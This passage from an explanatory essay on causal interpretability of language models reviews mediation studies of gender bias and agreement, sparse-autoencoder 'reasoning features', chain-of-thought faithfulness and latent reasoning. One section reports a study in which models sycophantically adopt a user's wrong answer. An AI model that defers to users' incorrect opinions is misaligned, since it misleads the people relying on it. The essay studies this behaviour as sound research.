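On a more cautious view, linguistic variables are proxies that help researchers choose which experiments to run. Claude's "totally" and "completely" may have been signs of a broader confidence, and the correlation between claim density and persuasion is a reason to test the effect of varying the number of claims, but it can't replace that test. Williams and colleagues defend a similar role for behavioural evidence, which researchers can use to identify what needs explaining and to rule out some explanations. A proxy can stop working as soon as someone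 acts on it. For example, if shoppers responded only to a chatbot's enthusiasm, limiting its word count would not change their response.

On a third view, only what happens inside the network counts as a mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be about the network itself, to refer to real entities within it, to trace a causal chain step by step, and to be falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts the same definition. A count of hedges fails at least the second requirement, because it measures the text rather than anything within the network.

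The best argument for this view is that the same words can have different internal causes, and the cause affects what the model will do next. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. It may have represented the request as toxic, or it may have reacted to the mention of a demographic group. The refusals could be identical, but a model that refuses for the first reason is much more likely to behave well on new requests.

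However, the definition sets the boundaries of a field of research, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that work outside that field can still be useful. The field is about why a network produces its output, so it can't explain why a reader found the output convincing.

These views differ in the evidence they call for:

| View of the feature | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
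|---|---|---|
| A mechanism for readers | Several ways of changing the feature move readers by a similar amount | Readers respond only when the edit also changes something else |
| A proxy | The feature predicts the outcome, but changing it alone does nothing | Changing it alone moves the outcome |
| A product of a model component | Changing the component changes the behaviour across many different wordings | The component responds only to particular words |

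### Mediators inside the network

Vig and colleagues looked for model components that mediate gender stereotypes in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

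The design is the same as in the hint experiments, except that a neuron (a single number in the network's calculations) takes the place of the chain of thought. To measure the indirect effect, for example, the researchers gave the model the sentence with "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". They repeated this for 169 professions in 17 sentence templates.

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much the processing of one word draws on earlier words. The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144. On a set of sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing just 10 heads had the same indirect effect as changing all 144, so they describe the bias as sparse. But they also found that many heads reduce the effect, so some of the other 134 have effects that cancel each other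 out, as in suppression.

The effects of changing each head separately nearly add up to the effect of changing all heads together. The difference was between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. Components can therefore be much easier to separate than features of text, such as the strategies and word measures that overlapped heavily in the shopping experiment.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the method to subject-verb agreement. A model should continue "The athlete" with "confuses" and "The athletes" with "confuse". The treatment changes the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, and the outcome is again a ratio of two probabilities. If a model favours the correct verb by 50 to 1 for both subjects, the total effect is 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499. In GPT-2, the total effect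 was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came directly after its subject.

GPT-2 had two mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. Transformer-XL also had two, while XLNet used one for all sentence structures. The more similar two structures were, the more of their important neurons they shared. These results support the third view, because a list of correct and incorrect verbs would not reveal how many mechanisms produced them. However, "mechanism" here means a pattern in the set of neurons that have large effects when changed one at a time, not a detailed account of how the network finds the subject.

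Attention heads gave consistent results for gender but not for agreement. The choice of mediator, which Mueller and colleagues survey, therefore matters inside the network too. Researchers can intervene on whole layers, attention heads, neurons, groups of neurons, or directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Testing every neuron in turn is easy, but the concepts that interest people often don't correspond to single neurons. Directions often match these concepts better, but researchers need an additional model to find the directions.

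The survey defines the indirect effect of a component z as:

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value the component naturally takes and z₂ is a value the researcher imposes. If z₂ is the component's value on a contrasting input, this is Pearl's natural indirect effect with the sign reversed. But z₂ can also be an average over many inputs, or zero. Suppose a component has the same value for "nurse" and "man", but the model can't write any pronoun without it. Changing "nurse" to "man" then has no natural indirect effect through this component, but setting the component to zero would ruin the output. Studies that use the second method show what a component does, but not how much of a treatment's effect passes through it.

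The main advantage of working inside the network is that a researcher can intervene exactly, by setting one neuron to a chosen value, leaving everything before it unchanged and running the model again. As with transplanted reasoning, this rules out confounding but may create combinations of values that never occur when the model runs normally.

### Components need interpreting too

We can intervene on a component exactly and still not know what it represents. In the gender experiment, an unbiased model would give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 1. It should still prefer "he" after "The man said that". If the ratio of "he" to "she" after that second prompt stayed at 13.1, the total effect would be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, even though the model has no stereotype about nurses. A neuron with a large indirect effect might therefore encode the stereotype, or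 only the fact that "man" is a male word.

Williams and colleagues trace part of this problem to the word "feature", which researchers use both for something in the network and for what that thing represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Intervening on a direction in the network can establish that this vehicle affects the answer, but the claim that it represents gender, doubt or a user's distress needs separate evidence.

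Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how such a claim can fail. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a few active features from a large set. Several earlier studies had looked for features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and interpreted them as reasoning features. Ma and colleagues selected the top 100 features by this criterion in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature.

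Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became active. For these features, a language model tried to write ordinary text that would activate them and paraphrases of reasoning that would not. No feature met the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning. They suggest this is partly because the training method penalises activity. Reasoning takes many forms, so representing it would need much more activity than representing a recurring word like "wait".

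The test is strict because it classifies each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting words, and it measures a change relative to how much the feature's activity normally varies. A feature that is almost inactive on ordinary text could count as word-driven even if it responds much more weakly to the inserted words than to real reasoning. A feature that detects "wait" might also help the model reconsider, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that wording and reasoning are often coupled. In their small test, amplifying features changed performance very little, which somewhat supports their scepticism. Wording can be a proxy for an internal state, and their results show at least that the reverse is also possible.

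### First-person and third-person opinions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tried to connect the two levels by tracing an effect of wording through the network. They gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, preceded by a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. A model that guessed at random would agree 25% of the time, so not all of this is sycophancy.

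Agreement was higher when the user stated the opinion in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else ("they believe"). The difference averaged 13.6%. The researchers call this an effect of grammatical person, but the prompts also differ in who holds the opinion. A model that defers to its user but not to third parties would show the same difference even if grammatical person had no effect of its own.

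The researchers converted the state of the network at each layer into a provisional answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the preference for the user's wrong answer became dominant around layer 19. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Copying activity from a run without an opinion into a run with one reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%.

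This patching experiment establishes less than it seems to, because the researchers copied activity at layer 32, the last layer. The model calculates its answer from that layer's output, so replacing the activity there largely replaces one answer with the other, and would do so for any treatment that changed the answer. Patching at layer 19 or earlier would give better evidence of where the opinion takes effect.

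The experiment compared prompts with and without an opinion. For the difference between first-person and third-person prompts, the researchers measured the network's internal activity but did no patching. First-person prompts moved the activity further from its state without an opinion, especially in the last layers. The two kinds of prompt also moved it in different directions. When the opinion came from an expert, the cosine similarity between these directions was −0.04, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite ones. These measurements show that the two kinds of prompt affect the network differently, but not that this difference causes the gap in agreement. The larger shift could simply reflect the model's answers changing more often.

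Another of their results suggests that internal differences of this kind don't reliably predict behaviour. Claiming expertise had a negligible effect on agreement, even though the internal representations of prompts with such a claim pointed in almost the opposite direction to those of prompts with a bare opinion (cosine similarities of −0.955 to −0.998). An internal difference between first-person and third-person prompts therefore can't by itself explain why agreement changes.

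Wang and colleagues also conclude that models don't encode the user's level of expertise, because prompts from beginners, intermediates and experts produce overlapping internal activity. But they compared this activity only along its main dimensions of variation, and expertise could be encoded in another. A direct test of the first-person effect would copy activity from third-person runs into first-person runs, one layer at a time, and measure how much of the 13.6% disappears.

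### Concepts that an answer shares with its reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ask whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it writes out its reasoning as when it answers without reasoning. They had five models answer questions from four datasets both ways. They used the same sparse autoencoder for both runs to list the features active at the point where the model gives its answer. They treated each feature as a concept and measured how much the two lists overlapped.

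Next, they removed the shared features from the run without reasoning and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer:

Δp = P(answer | original activity) − P(answer | activity without the shared features)

Overlap was a poor predictor of this effect. When overlap was above its median, Δp was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated. A researcher who saw the same concepts in the reasoning and the answer therefore could not infer that those concepts had a large causal effect.

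Removing the shared features as a group lowered the answer's probability considerably, while removing the same number of random other features had almost no effect. Removing the strongest features lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones, so strength may explain part of the result. The researchers addressed this by also removing random features chosen to produce a change of similar overall size, and this had almost no effect either.

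Some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning. For a question about Chinese folk art, the important internal features included one for translation from Chinese to English in exam-style text. The quoted reasoning discusses the crisis facing folk art and rejects some of the other options, but it doesn't mention translation. This supports the view that text is an incomplete record of what drives an answer. However, the feature's description was generated automatically and could be wrong in the ways that Ma and colleagues describe.

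The study includes only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. This avoids confusing faithfulness with improvements in performance, but it excludes the cases where the reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where written reasoning is most likely to be a mechanism. The main test also removes features from the run without reasoning, so it shows what the direct answer depends on. The researchers found similarly large effects when they repeated the removal in the run with reasoning, but they did not change the text and trace the consequences through the network.

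### Hidden states against written text

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses. Reasoning might happen mainly in the network's hidden states, with the text as a partial report. It might happen mainly in the text. Or most of the benefit might come from extra computation, whatever form it takes. Wang argues for the hidden-state hypothesis as the default assumption, but not for every task.

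There is some evidence for each of three explanations of why written reasoning helps: the text itself, the extra computation and the hidden states. Pipelines that force the answer to depend on visible steps support the role of text. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces the words, which supports extra computation. Researchers have also improved accuracy by adjusting a few internal features without any written reasoning, which supports hidden states. Many studies can't separate these explanations, because asking a model to write out its reasoning changes all three at once.

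Wang tested methods of each kind on three open models, using equal compute. On ordinary problems, methods that adjusted hidden states beat the next best kind by about 2 percentage points. Text-based methods led by a similar margin on tasks that required a visible plan or checked steps, and sampling or searching through more answers led by about 3 points on problems that rewarded search. The pattern is more convincing because Wang assigned the tasks to these categories in advance. But a task that checks the visible steps inherently favours text-based methods.

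A hidden state also had to pass several tests before Wang accepted it as a mediator:

- **Precedence:** the state predicts the outcome before the decisive step appears in the text.
- **Necessity:** removing the state does more harm than a comparable sham intervention.
- **Sufficiency:** copying the state from a correct run into an incorrect one helps more than copying a random state.
- **Specificity:** the effect clearly exceeds that of the strongest sham.

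A final comparison measures how much better the model does with the state preserved and the text corrupted than with the text preserved and the state removed.

| Task | Early prediction (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Removing the state | Copying in the correct state | State's advantage over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated problems, ordinary | 0.72 | −9.4 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| School maths, ordinary | 0.70 | −8.6 | +6.3 | +4.9 |
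| Generated problems, visible steps required | 0.67 | −4.7 | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Questions with a required retrieval plan | 0.66 | −5.0 | +2.7 | −1.9 |

These tests are more demanding than a regression on word counts, and the hidden state passes them on all four tasks. The evidence on precedence is the weakest, because a score of 0.72 is well short of perfect and the state may partly reflect the problem's difficulty rather than an already determined answer. In Qwen3-8B, the score on ordinary generated problems rose from 0.71 at the end of the prompt to 0.86 just before the answer, so much of the relevant information appeared while the model was writing.

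The last column is harder to interpret because the network computes its hidden states from the text so far, and those states determine the next word. If the text affects the answer by changing the hidden state, then corrupting the text while preserving the state should do little harm. This test measures only the text's direct effect, the part that bypasses the state. In Qwen3-8B, that effect was 1.6 points on ordinary generated problems and 5.8 points when the task required visible steps.

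A small direct effect is therefore compatible with a large total effect. A flu vaccine protects a child by producing antibodies, but the same test would rank the antibodies above the vaccine, because a child who keeps the antibodies is protected without the injection, while a child who has the injection but loses the antibodies is not. To find out whether the text matters, a researcher has to corrupt it and let the hidden state change as a result. If accuracy falls, and restoring the state restores accuracy, then the text and the state are both part of one causal chain.

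Wang lists results that would count against the preference for hidden states, such as repeated findings that changes to the text have more influence than matched changes to the state. The preference also concerns only how models reach their answers. Even if hidden states explain every answer, a person reading a persuasive message sees only its text.

Some experimental models reason without writing any text. In a method called Coconut, the network feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the advantage of this approach as letting a hidden state represent several possible next steps, whereas a written word commits the model to one. Researchers can intervene on the hidden state directly, but as with text, they still have to test whether it causes the model's behaviour. *The Weight of Silence* argues that in a chess-playing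 model, the network's weights matter more than the hidden states, which many had assumed such models consult like a scratchpad. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies causal analysis to Coconut and a related method. The warning in its title also applies to hedge counts, which do not by themselves explain a model's behaviour.
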